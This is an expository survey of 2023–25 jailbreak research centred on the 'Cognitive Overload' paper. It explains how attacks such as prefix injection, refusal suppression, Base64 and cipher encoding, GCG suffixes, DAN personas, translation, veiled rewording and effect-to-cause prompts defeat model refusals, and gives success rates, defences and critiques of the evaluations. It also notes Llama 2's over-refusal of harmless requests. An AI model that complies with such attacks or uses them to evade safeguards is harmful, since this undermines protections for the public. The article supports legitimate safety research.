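# Nan Xu's "Cognitive Overload" paper and the jailbreak research of 2023–24

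## Jailbreaks and their explanations before the paper, 2023

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Users began trading jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and during 2023 researchers started to ask why they worked. In November 2023, Nan Xu and five co-authors proposed an explanation based on the psychology of working memory. They argued that a model stops refusing when a prompt demands too much of it, and they tried to overload models with unfamiliar languages, rewordings that avoid sensitive terms, and requests to reason from an outcome back to its cause. By then, researchers had already proposed two other explanations and identified several families of attack.

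### Safety training, access and success rates

Chatbots in 2023 went through several kinds of training. Pretraining taught the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Further training taught it to follow instructions. Safety training taught it to refuse harmful requests, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the training favours the kind they prefer. None of this reliably deletes what the model learned in pretraining, so a model that refuses to explain how to hot-wire a car can often still explain it. Jailbreaks exploit this to get answers the model was trained to refuse.

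Attacks differ in the access they require. A black-box attack requires only the ability to send prompts and read replies, which is all the access an ordinary customer of ChatGPT or Claude has. A white-box attack also uses the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so it works directly only on models whose weights the attacker can obtain. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training by further training, without needing a jailbreak prompt. White-box attacks matter here mainly because the prompts they produce sometimes work on closed models too.

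Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered. Rates from different papers are not directly comparable, because each team decides what counts as an answer. *Do Anything Now*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), counted a reply only if it did what the question asked, so a description of botnets did not count when the question was how to make one. Other teams accepted any harmful reply on the right topic, accurate or not. The choice of requests matters as much. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of the questions that Shen and colleagues used, which included requests for legal and financial advice, but 3% of the main set of requests in the best-known study of the period. All of these figures are for 2023 models and are a poor guide to current systems.

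### Two failure modes

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023) traced jailbreaks to two faults in how developers trained their models.

Wei and colleagues called one of the causes competing objectives. A model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these against each other. In prefix injection, one of the attacks they built on this idea, the prompt asks the model to begin its reply with a harmless, agreeable phrase. The model complies because training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. After that phrase, a refusal is unlikely, since in ordinary text a refusal seldom follows warm agreement. Refusal suppression also makes a refusal unlikely, by imposing style rules that exclude its usual wording. Wei and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective itself. The objective for InstructGPT,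 the OpenAI model that GPT-4's training built on, includes a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model and a term for performance on pretraining text, so even safety training trades safety off against pretraining.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model gains abilities in pretraining that its safety training doesn't cover, because pretraining draws on far more varied text. The main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. Large models learn it in pretraining and can follow instructions written in it, but safety training probably includes no Base64 examples. The model understands the request and replies as if it had no safety training. Other examples from Wei and colleagues are simple ciphers, swapped synonyms, odd output formats, translation into other languages (which Yong and colleagues tested that autumn), and distractor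 instructions, which place the harmful request among several unrelated ones.

To test the scheme, they tried thirty methods, including a control that sent each request unaltered, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main set held 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which records deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The developers had therefore already worked on requests of this kind. They then tried the three best attacks on 317 further requests, which GPT-4 had written and which they did not look at until they had collected the replies. They labelled about 5,500 replies by hand as refusals, as harmful and on topic, or as unclear, but did not grade their accuracy.

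The table gives the share of the 32 requests that drew a harmful, on-topic reply in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

| Attack | Failure mode | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request sent unaltered | control | 3% | 0% |
| Combination of five techniques | both | 94% | 81% |
| Combination of four techniques | both | 69% | 84% |
| AIM, a popular persona prompt | competing objectives | 75% | 0% |
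| Distractor instructions | mismatched generalization | 44% | 47% |
| One distractor, then withdrawn | mismatched generalization | 19% | 0% |
| Base64, request and reply | mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% |
| Refusal suppression | competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| The same with its rules inverted | ablation | 0% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| The same with a neutral greeting | ablation | 6% | 0% |

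With 32 requests, each one accounts for about three percentage points, so small differences in success rate mean little. The large differences persisted on the 317 new requests, where the combination of five techniques succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude. An attacker who could try every method would have succeeded on all 32 original requests against either model. Claude v1.3 refused AIM every time and also failed to answer a harmless question about a mythical creature in the same prompt, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. That training gave no protection against Base64 or distractors.

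The ablations, which altered one part of an attack to test whether its success depended on that part, support the competing-objectives explanation rather well. Inverting the rules in refusal suppression, so that they invited apologies and disclaimers, cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 25% to zero. The inverted prompt is about as long as the original and has about as many rules, so the number of things to keep track of can hardly explain why the original succeeded.

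In the Base64 ablations, encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude, while asking only for an encoded reply succeeded 6% and 3% of the time, respectively. The attack needed both, so unfamiliar input alone does not explain it. Wei and colleagues inferred that the opening of the reply also affects whether the model refuses, an effect that prefix injection exploits. The clearest example of mismatched generalization therefore seems to depend partly on competing objectives, the other failure mode.

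Of these results, the one for distractors comes nearest to Xu's later idea, since a series of unrelated tasks can naturally be seen as a burden. Wei and colleagues saw it as one more kind of input that safety training had missed. Their variants give mixed evidence on whether workload matters. A prompt with a single trivial task, withdrawn at the end, did much worse than the full version, as would be expected if workload mattered. But another prompt reached only 12% on each model, even though it demanded more work, asking for a sonnet, a limerick and a haiku alongside the harmful request. The variants cannot settle the question, because they also differ in where the harmful request sits and Wei and colleagues did not design them to vary workload.

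Larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64, and 91% of its replies to the Base64 attack were unclear and only 3% harmful. Given input beyond its ability, it mostly produced unusable output rather than complying. GPT-4 could read Base64 and answered 34% of the requests harmfully. AIM worked better on GPT-3.5, at 97% against 75% on GPT-4. The larger model thus resisted some old attacks better but was open to new ones that its predecessor could not understand.

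"Jailbroken" mainly recommended "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot read Base64, for example, will not catch a harmful request written in it. The paper predicted that the problem would grow with capability, and suggested that a successor to GPT-4 might follow instructions in ciphers that GPT-4 could not reliably handle. It also argued that more data and larger models would not resolve competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what the training optimizes.

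They had no access to the weights or training data of GPT-4 or Claude, and they acknowledged that they had confirmed the two failure modes only indirectly. They showed that the two ideas are useful for designing attacks, which is real evidence but leaves open what goes on inside the model. Mismatched generalization can also account for almost any successful attack, since nearly any prompt that works is, in some sense, one that safety training failed to cover. The category therefore does not rule out much.

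### Machine-searched suffixes

Later the same month Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the writing of jailbreaks. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, leaves the harmful request as it stands and appends a short string, often gibberish, that a computer search has chosen. The search does not aim at any particular harmful text. It aims at the opening of the reply, and tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

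L = −log p(affirmative opening | request + suffix)

The smaller L is, the more likely the model is to begin by agreeing, and once it has, it tends to continue. GCG in effect automates prefix injection, which would make it a case of competing objectives.

The search needs open weights because there are too many possible strings to try them all, so the program relies on gradients, which can only be computed from the weights. The gradients estimate how much changing the token at each position would lower L. The program tests a sample of the promising changes, keeps the best and repeats. Even with gradients, the search is slow work for a computer. Jain and colleagues say it takes 513,000 model evaluations, and five to six orders of magnitude more computation than comparable attacks on image classifiers.

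To reach closed models, Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that worked on many requests at once against Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chatbots, and then sent those suffixes to commercial systems. Only this transfer step is black-box. They tested it on 388 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions that they published with the attack (520 in the released set, 500 by the paper's count). Many later studies reused the set. Counting a request as answered if any of their suffixes worked, they reported success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The best single suffix reached 34.5% on GPT-4. They suspected that the gap between companies arose because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs, so a suffix tuned to Vicuna was already partly tuned to OpenAI's models. If that is right, the 2.1% is weak evidence of Claude 2's general robustness.

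In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how GCG suffixes work inside open models, mainly Gemma 2, a small model from Google. They found that a successful suffix dominates the model's internal state at the last few positions before the reply begins, while the influence of the harmful request there nearly vanishes. Blocking the flow of information from the suffix to those positions made the attack fail, and a milder intervention on the same mechanism at least halved its success with little harm to the model's usefulness. This resembles overload in that one part of the prompt crowds out another, but a GCG suffix does so without giving the model a demanding task.

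An early defence against GCG exploited the strangeness of its suffixes. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Its logarithm is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token based on those before it. Gibberish scores higher than fluent prose. In September 2023, Jain and colleagues tested a filter that rejected any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain AdvBench request, and it caught essentially every GCG prompt. When they changed the search to favour fluent suffixes as well, the attack became much less effective before it could reliably get past a version of the filter that checks the text in short stretches. However, the filters also flagged up to about one in ten ordinary prompts, a rate they called untenable if flagged prompts are simply dropped.

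The perplexity filter later proved weak against determined attackers. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports suffixes, adapted to the filter, whose perplexity fell well below that of natural prompts. A filter for gibberish also cannot catch attacks in readable prose, which included most of the jailbreaks people wrote by hand in 2023. In a related setting, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports excellent detection of unreadable strings but poor detection of readable ones.

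### Personas

The best-known of these was DAN, short for "do anything now", which appeared on Reddit before the end of 2022. It tells the chatbot to play a character free of the usual rules. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and found that DAN and its close variants were the earliest and most widespread family. They tested 55 prompts from the eleven largest families on 390 questions. Five of the prompts had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI repeatedly patched its models, and users kept rewriting their prompts. After an update on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time, but changing a tenth of the words in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

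Wei and colleagues classed DAN as a case of competing objectives. The prompt gives dense instructions on how to play the part, which engages the model's instruction following, and requires replies to start with the character's name, which works like an injected prefix.

In November 2023, the same month as Xu's paper, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) automated the persona attack in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. GPT-4 wrote a question for each of 43 prohibited categories, invented characters who would willingly answer it, and drafted prompts that put a target model into those roles. The researchers collected 45 replies per category from each model, spending under $3 and ten minutes per category. The share of harmful replies rose from 0.23% to 42.5% on GPT-4, from 1.4% to 61.0% on Claude 2 and from 0.23% to 35.9% on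 Vicuna. These figures may be underestimates, since the automatic grader missed about a third of the replies that human readers judged harmful.

These numbers still need careful interpretation, because many of the questions were innocuous on their face, such as how someone might spread their perspective widely, and a model without a persona could answer them harmlessly. In those cases the persona changed the content of the answer more than it overcame a refusal, so the experiment measures something slightly different from the tests in *Jailbroken*. Even so, Claude 2, which had almost entirely resisted transferred GCG suffixes, was the most vulnerable of the three models to personas. Shah and colleagues did not attribute their results to a particular failure mode, but the method closely resembles DAN and so fits most naturally under competing objectives.

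### Ciphers

After *Jailbroken*, the main evidence for mismatched generalization came from cipher attacks. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (August 2023), Yuan, Jiao and colleagues held whole conversations with OpenAI's models in cipher. Their prompt cast the model as an expert in a cipher, explained the cipher and gave a few enciphered examples of unsafe exchanges. The harmful question followed in the same cipher, and a simple program decoded the reply. The researchers drew questions from eleven areas of harm, in English and Chinese, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

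The most effective English encoding was ASCII, which replaces each character with its standard numeric code. It produced unsafe replies 23.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 72.1% on GPT-4. Unicode was the most effective encoding for Chinese, with rates of 17.4% and 45.2%. With the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places, GPT-3.5 gave no valid replies, while 94% of GPT-4's replies were valid. As with Base64, the more capable model was more vulnerable, and Yuan and colleagues wrote that their study "confirms and extends" the earlier finding on mismatched generalization.

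Their own ablations complicate that explanation. On questions about crime, GPT-4's rate of unsafe replies under the ASCII attack fell from 68.3% to 6.5% without the unsafe examples, and to 2.0% with harmless examples in their place. Much of the attack's success seems to have come from showing the model unsafe examples. A version with no cipher, which told GPT-4 that the conversation was in "Cipher Code" and gave unsafe examples in plain English, reached 70.9%. The same examples without that instruction produced a rate of 1.0%. This version contained no unfamiliar encoding for safety training to have missed, though the authors suggested that mentioning a non-natural language might itself take the model outside its safety training. The results for Morse code and the Caesar cipher support the original explanation better, since GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies 39.7% and 25.6% of the time after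 harmless examples.

A cipher jailbreak could work only if the model could read the cipher. Ciphers made by scrambling the alphabet at random failed even with more than ten examples, presumably because pretraining had not prepared the model for them. But being able to read a cipher did not always lead a model to give unsafe replies. Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the ASCII prompts about crime, and none of those replies was unsafe.

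## The Cognitive Overload paper, November 2023

While Wei and colleagues had looked for the cause of jailbreaks in how developers train models, *Cognitive Overload* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looked at how much a prompt demands of the model. Nan Xu, the first author, was then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind. She had just worked on *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a jailbreak that uses a genetic algorithm to generate new prompts from handwritten ones, keeping them readable enough to pass a perplexity filter. Xu and colleagues posted *Cognitive Overload* on 16 November 2023, revised it in February 2024, and published it that June in the Findings of NAACL, a companion volume to a large computational linguistics conference.

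### The theory and the set-up

The psychologist John Sweller set out cognitive load theory in 1988. It starts from the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about. A task that demands more than working memory can hold overloads it, and learning and reasoning suffer. Much of the research that followed concerns how to design lessons that leave students with spare capacity.

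Xu and colleagues applied the idea to language models, arguing that models increasingly think and reason as people do. They built three kinds of prompt that seemed demanding and counted how often models stopped refusing. They did not define load for a language model, measure it, or say what in the network would correspond to working memory. Other researchers later tested whether load caused the models to stop refusing.

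Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on ten open models and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. By their classification, six of the open models (the Vicuna, WizardLM and Guanaco families) had no safety training of their own. The two MPT models had been trained to imitate good answers, and only Llama 2 and ChatGPT had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback and red-teaming. The results for Llama 2 and ChatGPT are therefore the most informative about why safety training fails. Vicuna is a partial exception because it refused at least 97% of plain AdvBench requests, possibly because its training data included ChatGPT outputs.

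The requests came from AdvBench and MasterKey, a smaller set covering eleven prohibited areas. The paper gives MasterKey's size as 55 questions, although most of its percentages fit a total of 45. Xu and colleagues counted a request as answered if the reply contained none of 28 typical refusal phrases, which they took from the GCG paper.

### Translation and language switching

A month earlier, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, had translated AdvBench into twelve languages, sent the translations to GPT-4 and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 engaged with 53% of the requests in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic, against about 1% in English. An attacker who tried each request in all four low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) would have succeeded on 79% of the requests, compared with 11% for the four high-resource languages.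 Yong and colleagues called this a case of mismatched generalization.

Xu and colleagues widened the test to 52 languages besides English for ChatGPT, and to between 19 and 27 for the open models, depending on what each supports. They ordered the languages by how far their word order is from that of English, whereas Yong and colleagues had grouped them by how much data exists. Xu and colleagues objected that the amount of data is a poor guide to a model's ability in a language, because GPT-4 scores higher on a standard knowledge test in Indonesian, Ukrainian and Greek than in Mandarin and Japanese, which have more data. Indonesian's word-order distance from English is 0.107, compared with 0.210 for Mandarin and 0.531 for Japanese.

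For Vicuna, MPT, Guanaco and ChatGPT, the attack success rate rose with a language's distance from English. The rate was high for WizardLM and low for Llama 2 in every foreign language. The paper shows these results only as graphs, without exact rates.

The trend fits the idea that harder input causes more failures, but it fits mismatched generalization about as well. Many of the most distant languages, such as Punjabi, Gujarati and Kannada, are also scarce in training data, so safety training probably covered them thinly. The figures from Yong and colleagues give some support to the idea that word order matters. Hindi had the highest success rate in the high-resource group and Bengali in the mid-resource group, and both languages put the verb last. But Zulu had the highest rate overall, and its basic order is subject, verb, object, as in English. "Cognitive Overload" covered 52 languages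 but none of the four low-resource ones that Yong and colleagues used, so it did not retest the cases where translation had worked best.

Language switching was the more original experiment. Xu and colleagues first asked the model a harmless question on a related subject, then made the harmful request in a different language. They used a passage from Wikipedia as the model's first reply, so that an early refusal could not influence the second. When the conversation switched from English to another language, Vicuna, Guanaco and the larger WizardLM model complied more often than when they were given the translated request alone. When it switched from another language to English, models refused in most cases.

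The overload account does not easily explain that asymmetry. Both orders make the model handle two languages and a change of subject between turns, so the load should be similar. The orders differ in the language of the harmful request, and the models mostly refused when it was English, the language that safety training covers best. Switching languages had an extra effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, which may come from overload or from a harmless opening that the model appears to have already answered.

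OpenAI released new versions of its models the same month, and Xu and colleagues tried the translation attack on two of them, GPT-4 Turbo and an updated GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used English and the three languages most distant from it, Punjabi, Gujarati and Kannada. Both models still gave replies that counted as answers to the translated requests. The team did not report trying the other two attacks on GPT-4 Turbo.

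### Veiled expressions

The next attack grew out of a side experiment on Llama 2. Translation attacks rarely succeeded against the model, and Xu and colleagues suspected that this was because it refused too much, not because it was robust. They took 520 harmless questions, inserted a short sensitive phrase from AdvBench into each, and asked the models to translate the result into French. Llama 2 refused far more often than the other models, and it refused many of the questions even without the inserted phrase. A faithful translation containing the word "illegal" would have counted as a refusal, but this flaw applies to every model, so it can hardly explain why Llama 2 stood out.

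If a stray phrase can trigger a refusal, then the model is probably reacting to words more than to meaning, and taking the words away might prevent the refusal. A veiled expression is a harmful request reworded without its sensitive words. Xu and colleagues had another model, Mistral 7B, produce three versions of each request:

- a plain paraphrase
- a paraphrase with an instruction to avoid sensitive phrases
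- a version in which Mistral first picked out the most sensitive word and then replaced it with a positive or neutral one

Plain paraphrase did not generally raise the success rate. The general instruction to avoid sensitive phrases worked on less protected models, such as Vicuna and Guanaco, and targeted replacement also worked on better protected ones. In the paper's comparison of defences, veiled requests succeeded 32.3% of the time on ChatGPT and 21.0% on the smaller Llama 2, both of which had refused every plain AdvBench request.

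This is good evidence that refusals in 2023 depended heavily on vocabulary, but weaker evidence of overload. A veiled request is about as long as the original and requires no extra work from the model except interpreting the euphemism. Wei and colleagues had already listed swapped synonyms under mismatched generalization, a description that doesn't rely on a theory of memory.

Replacing the most sensitive word in a request with a positive one can turn it into a different, harmless request, and a helpful reply to that would still count as a successful attack. Xu and colleagues wrote that Mistral's paraphrases kept a similar meaning, but gave no figure for how often.

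### Effect-to-cause reasoning

The last attack has the model work back from an outcome to the acts that could have led to it. The prompt describes a fictional person who stood trial for the harmful act and went free, and the model has to suggest how that happened. In Xu and colleagues' account, the overload arises because the reasoning task is a "competing objective" for the model's safety check, the term Wei and colleagues had used in July.

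The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that counted as answered in Xu and colleagues' tests. They reported no veiled-expression figure for two of the models.

| Model | Plain request | Veiled expression | Effect-to-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.0% | 32.3% | 88.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.2% | 18.1% | 43.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.1% | 38.1% | 50.2% |
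| Vicuna 13B | 0.8% | – | 68.1% |
| Guanaco 7B | 33.3% | 47.9% | 83.8% |
| Guanaco 13B | 13.8% | – | 68.3% |
| MPT 7B chat | 5.4% | 20.8% | 45.2% |
| MPT 7B instruct | 93.1% | 94.4% | 93.8% |

ChatGPT's rate on MasterKey rose from 31.3% to 84.4%, the most striking result in the paper. The results for MPT 7B instruct are uninformative because it answered almost everything even before the attack.

The 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna were jailbroken more often than the 7-billion-parameter versions, while the larger Guanaco model was jailbroken less often than the smaller one. If overload were the cause, one might expect larger models to resist better because they have more capacity. Three pairs of models are too few to settle much, but the gap between the Llama 2 models is large, at 5.0% for the smaller and 43.5% for the larger. It is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding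 that a more capable model can be open to attacks that a weaker one cannot follow.

A reply to this kind of prompt can also be on topic but harmless. For example, it might say that the fictional defendant was innocent or that the witnesses were unreliable. Such a reply contains no refusal but gives an attacker nothing useful, and the paper does not report how many of ChatGPT's replies were like that.

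### Two defences

Xu and colleagues also asked whether methods for reducing students' cognitive load would protect models. Teachers use worked examples, which show a learner a solved problem before setting a new one. As an equivalent, the researchers gave the model one or two sample exchanges in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Their equivalent of removing classroom distractions was an added instruction warning the model to look for unsafe content before answering. Both defences already existed, but the link to cognitive load was new.

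These are the success rates of effect-to-cause reasoning on AdvBench with each defence in place.

| Model | No defence | One example | Two examples | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 88.3% | 46.5% | 42.6% | 61.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 50.2% | 51.2% | 35.5% | 74.1% |
| Guanaco 7B | 83.8% | 83.4% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
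| MPT 7B chat | 45.2% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 37.4% |
| MPT 7B instruct | 93.8% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 98.0% |

"Cognitive Overload" concludes in its abstract that existing defences "can hardly mitigate" the attacks, which understates how much the examples helped some models. A single example stopped the attack on the larger Llama 2 and roughly halved its success rate on ChatGPT. Most of the models that gained little had little safety training. The examples helped ChatGPT less against veiled expressions, where one example lowered the success rate from 32.3% to 28.1% and two lowered it to 23.6%. On Guanaco, one example raised the rate from 47.9% to 88.8%. The warning worked less well overall, and it raised the rate for veiled expressions on Vicuna from 38.1% to 67.3%.

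These numbers are hard to read as support for the theory, because the sample refusals may work simply by giving models something to imitate, much as unsafe examples drew unsafe replies in the cipher experiments of Yuan and colleagues. The team also did not report how often the defended models refused harmless requests. Llama 2 already refused too many, and a rate of zero might have meant refusing considerably more.

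### What counted as an answer

All of these rates depend on the list of refusal phrases, which can misclassify replies in both directions. The list includes "I can't assist" and "I can't provide", but a refusal worded "I can't help with that" would match none of the phrases and count as a successful jailbreak. The list also includes the single word "illegal", so a reply to an effect-to-cause prompt that mentioned illegally obtained evidence would count as a refusal, however much harmful detail it gave.

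Translation adds another source of error. To save money, Xu and colleagues translated the foreign-language replies back into English with a small, free model before searching them for the refusal phrases. A refusal in Kannada therefore counted as one only if its translation used nearly the right English words.

Garbled or confused replies matter more, because they contain no refusal. Yong and colleagues labelled these separately. In Hmong, 29% of GPT-4's replies engaged with the harmful request, 5% refused, and about 67% were unclear, often because GPT-4 had only named the language or translated the request into English. If none of the unclear replies contained a listed phrase, Xu and colleagues' method would have given Hmong a success rate of about 95%. A success rate that rises with distance from English could therefore be partly due to models understanding less of what they were asked.

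Xu and colleagues acknowledged that an incomplete list could inflate the rates and that some "successful" replies might be off topic. They also said their study was limited because they had not considered the quality of the replies. They decided against using another model as a judge because that would introduce other errors.

They did make a partial check with two preference models, which score a reply by predicting how much people would like it. ChatGPT's replies to the translated requests scored about as low as sample harmful replies from AdvBench, and well below ordinary replies to harmless questions. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that the replies were harmful, reasoning that both models could distinguish harmful replies from benign ones because they had been trained on a human preference dataset published by Anthropic.

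For one of the two scorers, SteamSHP-XL, that reasoning looks mistaken. The documentation for a smaller version, Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, says that the training used only the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, and warns against using the model to detect toxicity or make ethical judgements. A low score from such a model means that a reply is unhelpful. Gibberish could get a low score as easily as dangerous instructions, so the check cannot rule out the problem it was meant to address. The other scorer, from the Open Assistant project, may have been better suited. The check also left out the replies to veiled expressions and effect-to-cause prompts.

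In February 2024, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) named the overload paper among several that treat the absence of a refusal as success. Souly and colleagues had begun to doubt such results after examining a jailbreak that used Scots Gaelic. Yong and colleagues had published the opening of a reply to it in which GPT-4 seemed to be giving instructions for a bomb. Souly and colleagues sent the same request to the same version of GPT-4 three times and read the full replies. Each began much like the published one, but its advice about planning, gathering materials and testing was too empty to help anyone build a bomb. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) later called the Scots Gaelic attack "at best only partially successful".

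That was one request out of 520, so it does not overturn the 43% figure. Yong and colleagues had also read the replies they got and counted only those that engaged with the request. But a reply can engage with a request and still be far from useful, as the replication shows.

Souly and colleagues then tested the scoring methods. Five people rated 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak, including translation, and the team compared their ratings with those of several automatic methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 higher than the human ratings on average, the largest overestimate of any method they tried. On GPT-3.5, its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated with the human ranking at −0.39, so the attacks it rated higher tended to be ones that people rated lower. The overload paper used the same method, though possibly with a different list of phrases.

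They argued that this happens because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open model whose makers had removed its safety training, so that refusals could not affect the result. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in protected models tended to draw the poorest answers from Dolphin. They found the same pattern when they gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, ordinary exam questions wrapped in the jailbreaks. Bowen and colleagues report that its accuracy fell from 75% to below 15% under every Base64 variant.

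This is closer to what Sweller's theory would predict than anything in the overload paper. An overloaded student gets worse at the whole task, and a model that has trouble reading a prompt might both miss the harm in it and answer it badly. An attack that worked this way would be less dangerous than its success rate suggests. The published rates for Xu's three attacks measure how often models' responses contained no recognizable refusal. They don't measure how often those responses would have been useful to an attacker.

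## Tests of the reasoning-load explanation, 2024–2026

All three overload attacks already had another explanation when the paper appeared. Wei and colleagues had listed translation and swapped synonyms under mismatched generalization, and Xu and colleagues themselves called effect-to-cause reasoning a competing objective. The reasoning-load explanation adds something only if it makes a prediction that the two older explanations don't.

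If the reasoning-load explanation is right and extra work crowds out a safety check, a model given the same harmful request should refuse less often as the surrounding work gets harder, and more often when it gets easier again. A model with more capacity should keep refusing under heavier loads. Under mismatched generalization, an attack's success depends on how unfamiliar the input is to safety training, so an easy but unfamiliar prompt can succeed where a hard but familiar one fails. Under competing objectives, one short instruction can be enough to make a model comply. The explanations differ most clearly on capacity. More capable models can follow more of the inputs that safety training did not cover, as GPT-4 did with Base64, so mismatched generalization can get worse as models improve.

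None of the experiments by Xu and colleagues varied load alone, since each attack also changed the language, the wording or the question. Two of their results still count against the load explanation, although they did not interpret them that way: the refusals of English requests after a switch of language, and the larger Llama 2 and Vicuna models' weaker resistance to effect-to-cause prompts. The same size pattern appears on MasterKey, again with the exception of Guanaco. The attack left the smaller Llama 2 at 20.0% but raised the larger one from 22.2% to 53.3%.

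### Stacking tasks

Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024), in *Cognitive Overload Attack*, tried to vary load in steps by adapting the dual-task method from psychology. In that method, people do two tasks at once, and researchers infer the load of the first from how much performance on the second suffers. In the paper, a model does irrelevant tasks, such as writing out numbers in words, before answering a question, and adding more of these tasks raises the load.

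They began with 100 harmless questions from a standard chatbot benchmark. Three other models scored the answers, and the scores fell as more tasks were added (p = 0.005 for the drop between successive levels). They also asked models to write code to draw an owl or a unicorn. The drawings became less recognizable at higher loads, and some models stopped producing working code. This is reasonable evidence that stacking tasks degrades a model's work, which Xu and colleagues had assumed without measuring.

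The evidence about refusals is weaker. Upadhayay and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on 91% of 232 harmful questions with GPT-4 and on all of them with Claude 3 Opus, and they present a curve that rises with load. But they started at the lightest load, moved up only after a failure, and counted a success at any level towards the total. This cumulative count can't fall, and it would rise even if load made no difference, because each level gives the attack another attempt. Each question also had several paraphrases, any one of which could succeed. Claude 3 Opus answered 213 of the 232 questions at the lightest level, so additional load could account for at most the other 19.

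GPT-4's results on a second set of 100 questions fit the load explanation better. The model answered none at the two lightest levels and 42 at the third. However, the levels differed in both the number and kind of chores, so one particular chore might have caused the jump.

The other problem is that they disguised the harmful question at every level by breaking up its text with extra characters. This is a standard case of mismatched generalization, so the attack results cannot be used to separate the effect of the chores from the effect of the disguise. Upadhayay and colleagues cited both older failure modes to explain why an overloaded model would answer, and did not treat the explanations as rivals.

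Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all six original levels and was good at spotting the hidden questions. The researchers then found new tasks by trial and error, changed how they hid the questions, and reached a 53% success rate. The initial resistance is what one would expect if capacity helps, but Sonnet was also newer than most of the other models and may have had better safety training.

In contrast, *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that long prompts with many parts reduced the refusal rate more in a 32-billion-parameter model, from 29.2% to 0.6%, than in a 14-billion-parameter one, from 21.5% to 4.0%.

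### Longer reasoning and a weaker refusal signal

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can vary how much reasoning comes before the reply. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open reasoning model. It complied with 27% of the requests when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned at its usual length, and 80% when a prompt encouraged much longer reasoning.

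If reasoning counts as load, the load explanation predicts this trend. But written reasoning also resembles scratch paper, which relieves a person's working memory. Without a definition of working memory for a language model, the theory could fit either result. The longest condition also used a different prompt, which may have had its own effect.

To look for a cause inside the model, Zhao and colleagues used the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity whose strength largely decides whether it refuses. Andy Arditi and colleagues had described it in 2024. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or vector. Researchers average these vectors over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, and subtract:

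r = average activity on harmful prompts − average activity on harmless prompts

Researchers can then measure how strongly a new prompt activates r, remove r from the model's activity, or add more of it. In Qwen3-14B, another open reasoning model, removing r raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding r cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

Zhao and colleagues next put the same harmless puzzle before every request and cut off the model's work on it at six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the refusal signal weakened on harmful requests but hardly changed on harmless ones. This test is much better controlled than adding tasks, because the prompt stays fixed, but it varies the length of the work and not its difficulty.

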